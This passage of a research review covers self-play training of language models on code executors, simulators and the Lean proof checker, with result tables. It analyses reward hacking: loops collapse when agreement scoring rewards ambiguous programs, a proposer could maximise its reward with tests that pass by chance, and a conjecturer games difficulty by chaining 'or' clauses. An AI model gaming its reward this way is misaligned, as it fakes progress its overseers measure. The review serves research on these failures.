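| SPICE and R-Zero | 20,000 documents | Qwen3-4B | 39.5 | 44.9 | 5.4 |
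| SPICE and R-Zero, run by Li, Li and colleagues | Mathematical documents | Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| WIST and R-Zero | Web pages found during training | Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 43.1 | 2.5 |
| R-Few and R-Zero | About 2,300 questions with answers | Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 49.9 | 1.7 |
| R-Few and R-Zero | About 2,300 questions with answers | Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| R-Few and R-Zero | About 11,600 questions with answers | Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 50.7 | 2.5 |
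| R-Few and R-Zero | About 11,600 questions with answers | Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 56.7 | 3.0 |
| *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, before and after outside questions | Up to 3,000 questions without answers | Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 55.7 | 2.1 |

*Average scores in percent; the last row covers mathematics only*

These figures show that modest amounts of outside material can improve a self-play loop by a few points. They do not show how much fresh data a loop needs per round, mainly because almost none of the experiments added new material every round. Dividing R-Few's 11,600 questions by its ten cycles gives 1,160 per cycle, but that is not a rate of supply, because the whole pool was available from the start and the loop could reuse any question. WIST looked for new pages throughout training, but Li, Li and colleagues did not compare different rates of supply.

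The units also differ. A SPICE document can be thousands of tokens long and support many questions, while a question from R-Few comes with one answer and the outside questions in the last row come with none. In all but the first and last rows, the systems compared also differ in other ways, so the gain is not due to the outside material alone.

Yu, Mou and colleagues list the quantity and distribution of starting data among the questions that research on self-play has largely left open. To measure how many new human-written questions a self-improvement loop needs per round, one could run the same loop for perhaps 30 rounds, adding 0, 100 or 1,000 questions each round. Other runs would get the same total number of questions at the start. If a steady supply kept the model improving after the runs with a single large batch had leveled off, the smallest supply that did so would be the rate the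 loop needed. RemoteZero ran the closest existing test, comparing a fixed pool with a growing one, but did not test for the smallest sufficient amount.

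## Experiments: code executors and simulators

Human questions and documents are limited, but a code interpreter can return a new result for every new program using very little compute. If these results are enough to sustain a self-training loop, a model trained through self-play with an interpreter should keep improving after one trained through self-play on majority votes has stopped.

### Absolute Zero

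In Absolute Zero, Python runs programs that the model writes, and the solver has to work out the output, the input or the program. When the solver has to find an input, Zhao and colleagues accept any input that produces the right output. If the program computes a × b − c and returns 369, the inputs 1, 400 and 31 are as good as 17, 24 and 39. When the solver has to find the program, it gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs. Python tests the program on the other half too, so a program that only lists the outputs the solver was given will fail.

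The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Each prompt includes some of the proposer's past tasks, and the new task has to be different. Using a fixed prompt lowered the 7B model's overall score from 46.8 to 43.8, whereas leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by only 1.4 points.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
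|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

*Average benchmark scores before and after Absolute Zero training*

The 7B coder model scored 50.4, higher than any model in the comparison that had trained on human-written problems. The best of those scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems, but it started from the general Qwen2.5 model. Starting from that same model, Absolute Zero's self-play reached 46.8, 1.8 points lower. With Llama, self-play also scored slightly lower than training on human-written problems, 19.2 compared with 20.5.

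The phrase "zero data" leaves out two outside sources, the interpreter and the pretrained model. Of the two, the pretrained model seems to determine how much the loop can achieve. Larger coder models gained more, and Llama gained least. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model leveled off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving. Much of the gain may be ability the models already had. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7B model scored 46.7 overall, almost exactly what the general model reached through self-play.

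*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same method on a slightly different set of coding tests. The 7B coder model again improved, from 54.9 to 59.5, but the 3B model's score fell from 52.1 to 51.5. The mathematics averages for the three coder models are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent check.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose from 15.6% to 24.1% in the 3B coder model and from 18.2% to 21.1% in the 7B coder model, but fell slightly in the general 7B model. When a separate language model reviewed the training and added comments to the prompts, the 7B coder model's rate was 16.2%. Python checks only whether programs and answers are right, so the reward doesn't protect the model's other existing qualities.

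### Admitting tasks and scoring answers

Pu and colleagues studied the executor's two jobs, admitting tasks and scoring answers, separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs, using a gate in some runs and no gate in others. The gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. They scored each answer either against Python's output or by the share of the solver's 16 attempts that agreed with it. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

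They ran the same seven configurations in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables.

| Proposer's tasks scored against | Solver scored by | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executor | Executor | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
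| Its own claim | Executor | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Executor | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

*The starting model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 in the small language*

On Python, every loop with the gate learned, including one in which the executor did no scoring. Using the executor's answers as well added only four points. Without the gate, every loop collapsed, even when Python scored both roles. The proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on details such as the arbitrary order of a collection or how Python displays decimals. A solver could follow such a program correctly and still fail to match the recorded output.

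Scoring by agreement favors ambiguous programs. For example, a program might print a set of words in an order that changes between runs. No reasoning can determine its output, but if all 16 attempts answer 0, each earns the maximum reward of 1. On an ordinary program, 12 matching correct answers and four different mistakes earn an average of only 0.58. The proposer's reward is also highest for tasks on which the solver never succeeds. In the ungated runs with agreement scoring, the solver's average reward exceeded its true accuracy by almost 1, the largest possible gap, within about 200 steps.

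Among these runs, the loop collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this reward made the proposer write cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. This explanation fits poorly with their view that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The experiment measured how fast the loops collapsed but did not isolate the cause.

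In the small language, every valid expression has exactly one integer result, so the language already excludes much of what the gate would filter out. Without a gate, solvers scored by the executor stayed near their starting accuracy, but solvers rewarded for agreement still got much worse. Ambiguous outputs therefore explain why executor scoring failed on Python, but agreement scoring can fail without them. The gains with the gate were a modest seven to ten points in this language, and the test's 150 problems imply a standard error of about four points.

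### How much the gate can leak

Pu and colleagues then scored the solver by agreement and let the gate admit a fixed share of the Python programs that failed its check. Accuracy late in training was 0.674 when the gate admitted none of the failing programs, 0.668 when it admitted 5% of them, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%.

The damage began well before it appeared in those scores. At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. The collapse took even longer to appear in a broader average of several tests, which was still 0.329 at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

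According to the theory of noisy verifiers, learning should continue at any leak rate below 100%, but the theory assumes a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, bad tasks that get through also affect what the proposer writes next.

Relaxing the gate later did not help either. Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps with a strict gate, and by step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. The same leak did almost no harm when present from the start, so some of this difference may be chance.

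### When the proposer runs out of tasks

Even with a perfect gate, the model stopped improving at about step 440. It learned quickly for about the first 160 steps, then more slowly as it practiced on stored tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data.

The interpreter could still have checked any number of new programs, but Pu and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the proposer, which could no longer generate enough new problems of suitable difficulty. Loosening the gate did not increase the supply of usable tasks. The share of tasks that qualified rose only after the solver had collapsed, because more tasks are challenging for a weaker solver.

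Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding outside tasks. They did not test this, but it resembles R-Few's addition of human questions to R-Zero. Testing it would show whether the ceiling comes from the proposer alone or whether the solver has reached its own limit.

### A real grader and a fixed set of problems

Such training can also fail for reasons other than a shortage of tasks. The rise and collapse in Lin's *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* occurred on human-written problems, with no proposer. The share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

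This was a single run, but Lin also restarted training from several points along it. After another 20 steps on the same kind of problem, the model from step 50 solved 81% of the problems, while the model from step 150 solved none. The training after step 50 had done damage that 20 more steps could not repair.

Lin's shorter runs, repeated with different random seeds, showed smaller declines. Each run had ten stages of 20 steps, with the model carried over from one stage to the next. On average, accuracy peaked at 34.3% during a stage and fell to 16.6% by the end of it. With GRPO, these averages rose to 36.9% and 20.4%, but the drop was almost as large. In separate tests, penalties for moving away from the reference model did not prevent collapse.

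Stopping early helped more. Lin started each stage from the previous stage's best model and limited the new stage to three steps more than the previous one had taken to peak. Final accuracy rose from 11.8% to 22.2%, still below the 25% at which the long run began.

According to Lin, over-optimization narrows the model around a few rewarded patterns and overwrites more general coding ability. Using only 50 problems per stage may have made this worse, but Lin did not test a growing supply of problems.

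### Bugs in real software

Real software contains many interacting files, so it offers a much wider range of tasks than a short Python function. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play at Meta in which one model alternates between inserting bugs into real code repositories and repairing them.

For example, the model might delete the code that applies discounts in a shop's software, then remove the tests that would have revealed the problem. The solver receives the removed tests as a specification and has to restore the missing behavior. The system accepts a bug only if the chosen tests pass on the original code and enough of them fail on the altered code. It also restores each altered file on its own and checks that at least one failing test then passes, which ensures that every altered file contributes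 to the bug. Failed repairs become new bugs for the solver, and these resemble the mistakes of working programmers.

After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731. Throughout training, it outperformed a model trained in the same repositories on human-written or human-curated issues and tests. Wei and colleagues report a typical standard error of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, so the gains are unlikely to be noise.

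Here too, a model that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept inventing new ones. Simply asking the model to insert bugs mostly produced trivial one-line changes, and asking it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Basing the bug-writer's reward on the solver's success rate brought almost no benefit over just rewarding valid bugs.

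People supplied the repositories, with all the necessary software installed, but no descriptions of the bugs or instructions for running the tests. The repositories contained human-written code, tests and a history of past changes. The model selected the tests that judged its repairs, but could choose only tests that existed in the original repository. The executor therefore checked the repairs against standards that people had already written down.

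### When the solver never succeeds

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains from its own implementation of the same kind of self-play. Starting with 101 real issues, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. Each figure varied by about 1.3 points between evaluation runs, so the gain could be noise. The experiment used a different starting model and different amounts of data and computation from Wei and colleagues' experiment, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

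A separate test suggests one reason. The model attempted each generated bug four times. All four attempts failed in 47 of the 63 groups and succeeded in three, so under GRPO the model could learn only from the other 13 groups, or 21%.

In 17 of the 47 groups where the weaker model always failed, a stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, repaired the bug at least once in four attempts. Liang and colleagues used such a model as a teacher. The student first trained on the teacher's verified repairs of bugs it could not fix itself, then attempted those bugs again. Finally, it trained with reinforcement learning on the bugs it now fixed some of the time but less often than the teacher.

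| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play by the student alone | 28.2 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs added | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |

*Percent of SWE-bench Pro issues solved; the untrained student solved 27.7% and the teacher 38.5%*

Tests can reject a failed repair but cannot show the solver a good one. The teacher supplied good repairs, so this loop had two outside sources of information, the tests and the teacher, in addition to the original issues. Because the teacher never changed, its contribution should shrink as the student approaches its ability and fewer bugs remain that only the teacher can repair. The experiment stopped well before that point.

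### Valid but unrealistic bugs

A bug can pass a validity check without resembling the bugs programmers write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a 7B model edit working Python programs in any way, as long as the result ran and failed at least one test. During training, the model's bugs became harder and a solver got better at repairing them. But on realistic bugs, especially those involving people, the solver's success rate rose early and then declined.

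Choi and colleagues added 900 reference bugs. People wrote a quarter of them and edited another quarter that a model had written, and two language models each wrote a quarter. The solver practiced on some of these bugs, and the generator earned extra reward for writing similar ones.

| Training | Average share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play, with reference bugs for the solver | 29.5% |
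| Self-play, with a similarity reward for the generator | 30.9% |
| Self-play, with both | 36.1% |

The reference bugs helped most when both roles used them, and even 50 of them helped somewhat. But the benefit was much larger for bugs that language models had written. On the purely human-written bugs, the success rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or fewer than two of the 127 test tasks. A reference set containing only human-written bugs raised it to 67.5%. A few realistic examples can therefore steer self-play toward a chosen kind of bug, but there is only weak evidence that they improve the repair of human mistakes.

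In addition to the 900 bugs, the outside data included the description, correct program and set of tests that people had provided for every training task.

### Agents that write their own tests

Many tasks, such as exchanging an item in a customer's order, have no ready-made test. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own tests. The model explores an environment with tools, such as a shop's order database. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks whether someone has carried it out, an example solution and three solutions that should fail. The system keeps the task only if the program accepts the example solution and rejects the other three.

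Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own successful attempts at 800 such tasks. Its average success rate on existing benchmarks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of this gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. Success in customer service rose much less, from 8.9% to 13.0% for a shop and from 2.5% to 4.2% for an airline.

The executor ensures that the parts of a task agree with each other, but the same model wrote all of them. If the model misunderstood a refund policy, the instruction, the solution and the check could all contain the same mistake. The only independent evidence is what each action does in the environment, which people built, including its tools and data. The model also wrote its tasks before training and did not update them as it improved, so the experiment shows that one round of training works but doesn't show that the process can continue.

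In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write tasks for agents to complete on synthetic copies of websites, along with programs that check the results. Each program inspects the final state of the site, for example whether an item is in the basket, so no model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. This makes the reward reliable within the copy, but whether the skill transfers to the real site depends on how closely the copy behaves like it.

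### Simulated physics and simulated people

Physics simulators can provide answers that ordinary software tests cannot. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) uses MuJoCo, a program that calculates how objects move. The system assembles random scenes from parts such as pulleys, blocks and slopes, simulates them, and turns the results into questions, for example how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The model never trains on real physics questions.

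After Qwen2.5-32B was trained on about 6,400 simulated questions, its score on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 19.8% to 25.2%. Four other models gained between 4.3 and 7.5 percentage points. The test had only 77 problems, so each gain amounts to roughly three to six problems, but all five models improved.

To keep the simulator's errors out of the training data, Prabhudesai and colleagues cut each recording where acceleration jumped, because blocks sometimes hit a pulley or fell off a slope in ways the question did not describe. They also accepted answers within 5% of the simulated value. This allows for small numerical errors, but if the simulated value were off by 10%, the system would still reward wrong answers and reject correct ones.

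A model can also get the right number by wrong reasoning. For example, it might treat a sliding block and the wedge beneath it as one object in a case where this doesn't affect the answer. The system therefore simulated each scene again with parts removed or fixed together, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15% of the questions.

The experiment showed transfer from simulation to written exam problems, which are also idealized. Real machines face friction, wear and other effects that a simulator may model poorly. People wrote the physics engine and the question templates, and defined the types of parts and the ways of connecting them. The loop can generate endless combinations of these parts, but it cannot discover a physical effect that the engine leaves out.

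Learned simulators predict an environment's responses from data instead of explicit rules, so they can also inherit a model's misconceptions. Zhou and colleagues used language models to simulate the customers in their service tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B in training and GPT-4o in the final test. An agent that practices with a simulated customer learns what the simulating model expects people to say, which may differ from what real customers say. This mismatch could be one reason for the small gains in customer service, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

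### The case for experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They think the most useful human data is running out, and that imitating people cannot produce new discoveries. An agent's experience becomes richer as the agent improves, and its rewards can come from measured results instead of human opinion. For instance, a health assistant could learn from its effect on a user's sleep and heart rate.

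Zhao and colleagues end their paper by welcoming readers to the "era of experience", but Absolute Zero covers only a small part of what Silver and Sutton proposed under that name. Its agent learns from a Python interpreter, whose rules never change. Measurements of a person's sleep, by contrast, would provide facts about the world that neither the model nor an interpreter contains.

The paper by Wei and colleagues contains a strong objection to relying on self-play alone, though it is not a reply to the essay. They argue that a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would learn very little of what real software contains.

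They also argue that self-play between a proposer and a solver lacks a safeguard that chess has. In chess, a player can win more only by playing better. A proposer can get its highest reward without teaching the solver anything. In Wei and colleagues' system, a valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s if the solver repairs it in a share s of its attempts, and −0.8 if s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the expected reward is

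1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

The proposer's expected reward is highest when p, the solver's chance of passing, is about 0.26. If the proposer could write the tests, it could write one that passes at random 26% of the time. It would then get the highest expected reward forever, and the solver would have nothing to learn.

Requiring repeatable results does not solve this. A test can calculate a seemingly random number from the text of the solver's code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different attempts pass or fail by luck. Even a proposer that avoids such tests could settle on one narrow skill, such as multiplication, and use longer and longer numbers to keep the difficulty constant.

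Self-play is also a poor way to learn how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones, which can't be deduced from the rules.

Wei and colleagues recommend grounding the proposer in large, varied sets of real-world data and limiting self-play so that the proposer does not learn to exploit its reward. They acknowledge that a proposer may never find the most extreme strategies in practice. Their argument applies to environments with fixed contents, where an agent can keep generating new tasks long after it has stopped learning anything useful from them. It does not apply to an agent that works with real customers or runs real experiments, because that agent keeps receiving information it did not create.

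## Experiments: formal proof checkers

In code self-play, a proposer that writes its own tests may write ones that code can pass by luck, and even a fair test covers only the inputs it tries. A formal proof checker avoids both problems because the proposer writes only the statement, one fixed program checks every proof, and a proof covers all cases. Formal mathematics is therefore useful for finding out whether a self-play loop with reliable verification keeps improving, and what else it needs.

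### What Lean checks

In Lean, statements and proofs are both code. The following theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P.

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The second is the proof, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q (hp and hq) and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the function returns what the statement requires. For longer proofs, people and models usually write tactics, commands that build such a function step by step, but the kernel checks the result the same way.

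An accepted proof is certain as long as the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) guarded against loopholes in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. They rejected any proof step that used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and any finished proof that relied on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

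The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A careless translation of a word problem about debt could therefore make a wrong answer provable. A statement with contradictory assumptions is also a theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. Hubert and colleagues had to correct errors of this kind in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems.

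Lean can help check a translation, but only against another formal statement. To train their translation model, Hubert and colleagues had a weak version of AlphaProof try to prove that each machine translation was equivalent to a trusted one. This check works only for problems that already have a trusted translation.

Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so it accepts a proof of 17 × 24 = 408 just as it accepts a proof of a major result.

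### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Every game of chess starts from the same position, and AlphaZero could reach all the others by playing. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no such starting position, so a prover needs a large and varied supply of statements to prove. These can be human problems translated into formal language or newly generated ones.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) combined the two. Its Self-play Theorem Prover started from a DeepSeek model that could already write Lean proofs and from about 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of human-written problems translated into Lean.

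The usual way to train on such a collection is expert iteration, in which the model attempts every statement, trains on the proofs that the checker accepts, and repeats. Progress stalls once the remaining statements are too hard. In a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, after the model had solved about 11.4% of the collection, it wrote 2.5 million attempted proofs of unsolved statements. Of these, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

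The Self-play Theorem Prover adds a proposer, which Dong and Ma call the conjecturer. It receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement. The conjecturer then trains on its most useful conjectures, which are those that the prover proves at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the lemma, and the conjecture must pass a filter for elegance. The prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more correct proofs to learn from.

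The Lean run produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the Isabelle experiments provide better evidence of self-play's effect. In those experiments, Dong and Ma took the same model at several points in training and continued with either self-play or expert iteration. Self-play improved the model faster from each starting point.

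They wanted an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data, but this run left more than 70% of the statements unsolved. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the conjectures also tended to cluster on particular topics, even though the seed theorems were diverse. Its own method generates conjectures from files in Mathlib, the main human-written library of Lean mathematics. From 40 files it produced 12,289 conjectures, of which 3,776 were valid and nontrivial (about 94 per file).

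### AlphaProof

AlphaProof began with much more human material. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about one million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem.

On 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and Lean could check either kind of proof, so even mistranslations provided practice.

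AlphaProof's scores on problems outside its training set rose throughout the main training run, which used about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). In each batch, 10% of the training examples came from Mathlib's human proofs and the rest from AlphaProof's own. AlphaProof had already trained on those human proofs, so they were not fresh data. The share of the 80 million statements that it had neither proved nor disproved kept shrinking, so it was gradually using up its supply of tasks.

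For each of the hardest problems, Gemini, guided by 791 examples, writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trains on these new problems together with the original.

| Method and average compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
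| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

*The IMO set excludes geometry; the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates*

Training on variants added about 15 points on the IMO problems and 17 on the Putnam problems, but it used a thousand times as much compute as the longest search. Increasing the search time 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, had added 10 to 12 points. If search had continued to improve at the same rate for each tenfold increase, a thousand times more compute would have added another 12 to 14. At equal compute, the variants might therefore have added only two or three points more than search, or a larger amount if longer searches bring diminishing returns.

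At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after experts had translated them into Lean. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Provers have since improved, and a public leaderboard of hard problems on Lean's website lists Axiom Math's prover with 264 solutions. The ranking does not show how much human data the provers used.

### Two hundred rounds of self-play

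In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues tested how far self-play can go with a small, fixed set of human-written problems. They started from a large collection of competition and textbook problems that a model had translated into Lean. They removed those that existing provers solved easily and those whose negation a prover could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random and dropped those that GPT-5 mini classified as impossible, which left 3,323 target problems.

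Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters, serve as conjecturer, solver and guide. In each round, the conjecturer writes one simpler, related problem for every target that the solver has not yet solved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks the attempts. The guide rates the new problems but does not train during the loop.

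The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. One is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if the problem is unsolved or among the easiest 30%. The other is the guide's score,

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

The guide rates a problem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The score cannot fall below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and a redundancy of 0. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. If the complexity were 3, the reward would be zero.

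To estimate where progress would end, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved at least once,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the limit the curve approaches. M sets the midpoint and B sets the steepness. With self-play, A was 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Self-play passed the limit for reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds.

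Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of these (about 130) within 8 million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have solved some of them with another 4 million attempts, though the fitted curves suggest that self-play would still be ahead.

After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more targets than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. This is less surprising given that the smaller model had by then made 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per target, including those at the conjecturer's problems.

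The share of targets solved at least once can never fall, so it would hide the kind of decline seen in R-Zero. But the share that the solver could prove within eight fresh attempts also rose steadily, which means the solver was not forgetting what it had learned. These scores all come from the training targets, so they do not show how much the model improved on new problems.

The fitted curve also predicts a plateau at 67.1%, which would leave about 1,090 targets unsolved however long the loop ran. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed, in which case the plateau would be higher if only provable targets were counted.

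### How the conjecturer degenerates

Without the guide, the conjecturer gradually found an easier way to earn its reward. After about 4 million attempts, it wrote many more problems that the solver could sometimes solve, but they helped less with the targets. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. Over 80% of the new problems (nearly all, according to another passage in the paper) had conclusions that joined many clauses with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets.

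Long chains of "or" probably score well because proving any one clause proves the whole statement. If a conclusion has five clauses and the solver can prove only one, picking a clause at random succeeds 20% of the time, which gives the conjecturer a difficulty score of 0.8. The solver practices guessing which clause to prove but may learn no new mathematics. Lean cannot prevent this, because every accepted proof is correct.

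The guide kept the generated problems close to the targets in length and in the share that contained "or". For a target about the sides of a triangle, the guided conjecturer was still writing useful problems in round 195. One of them assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural way to split the target into cases.

The guide affected the results less than it affected the problems. Removing it lowered the fitted limit by only 1.6 points, to 65.5%, and the limits are uncertain by about 1.1 points. But the guided version was ahead at every stage of training, so the benefit is probably real.

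Showing the conjecturer unsolved targets mattered more. When it received neither targets nor the guide's ratings, it wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. A conjecturer that saw the targets but did not train wrote a fixed range of problems, which helped somewhat until the solver had learned them.

The solver can also stop the conjecturer from learning. When trained with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver soon gave nearly the same proof in every attempt, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so adding self-play brought essentially no benefit over CISPO alone. The main runs avoided this with a simpler method that trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it proved in at most half its attempts.

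### What still came from people

During the 200 rounds, the fresh data consisted of Lean's verdicts on new proofs, and these were enough for a long period of improvement on a fixed set of targets. Nobody added human-written problems or proofs.

People had supplied a great deal beforehand, including the original target problems, Lean itself and the mathematics used to train the starting model. Bailey and colleagues also set the guide's standards by watching a long test run, looking for flaws in the generated problems and revising the guide's instructions until it rated flawed problems lower. Other models contributed too. GPT-5 mini did the screening, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 sample ratings that taught the guide the required format.

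Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which conjectures led to solved targets. As the solver came closer to solving a target, it trained on more of that target's conjectures. This fits the idea that the conjectures served as stepping stones, but it would also happen if the solver were simply getting better at that kind of problem.

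Minimo, a 2024 system discussed in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), learned to conjecture and prove theorems starting with only axioms. It worked in a much simpler setting than Lean, with a finite set of possible proof steps, and ran for five rounds, compared with more than 50 for the Self-play Theorem Prover. It had a similar weakness, as its conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper. Minimo shows that a prover can start improving itself without human mathematics, but not that it can reach advanced mathematics that way.

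### When the proved set can grow exponentially

Chen and Li also worked out conditions under which self-play would keep expanding what a prover can prove. They represent all theorems as an infinite graph. Two theorems can be linked only if the success rates of every prover of a given type differ by at most p/2 between them, where p is the success rate that counts as knowing a theorem. If p is 80%, a prover that knows a theorem succeeds at least 40% of the time on each theorem linked to it, so ten attempts have at least a 99% chance of producing a proof.

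In each round, the prover trains on a distribution of theorems with known proofs. The conjecturer moves at random from these theorems to their neighbors and discards any neighbor on which the prover's success rate is below p/2. The remaining theorems and their new proofs become the next round's training data.

The crucial assumption is that the graph is well connected. Take any finite set of theorems and count the links of each one. At least a fraction 1/κ of this total must lead outside the set, for some fixed number κ. If training leaves the prover below the required success rate on at most a fraction ε of its training distribution, the number of theorems it knows after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

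((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). For example, suppose every theorem has four neighbors and the graph has no loops. More than half of the links counted for any finite set then lead outside it, so κ can be 2. With an ε of 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε is 12.5% or more, the result no longer guarantees growth. If only a tenth of the links lead outside, ε must be below 0.5%.

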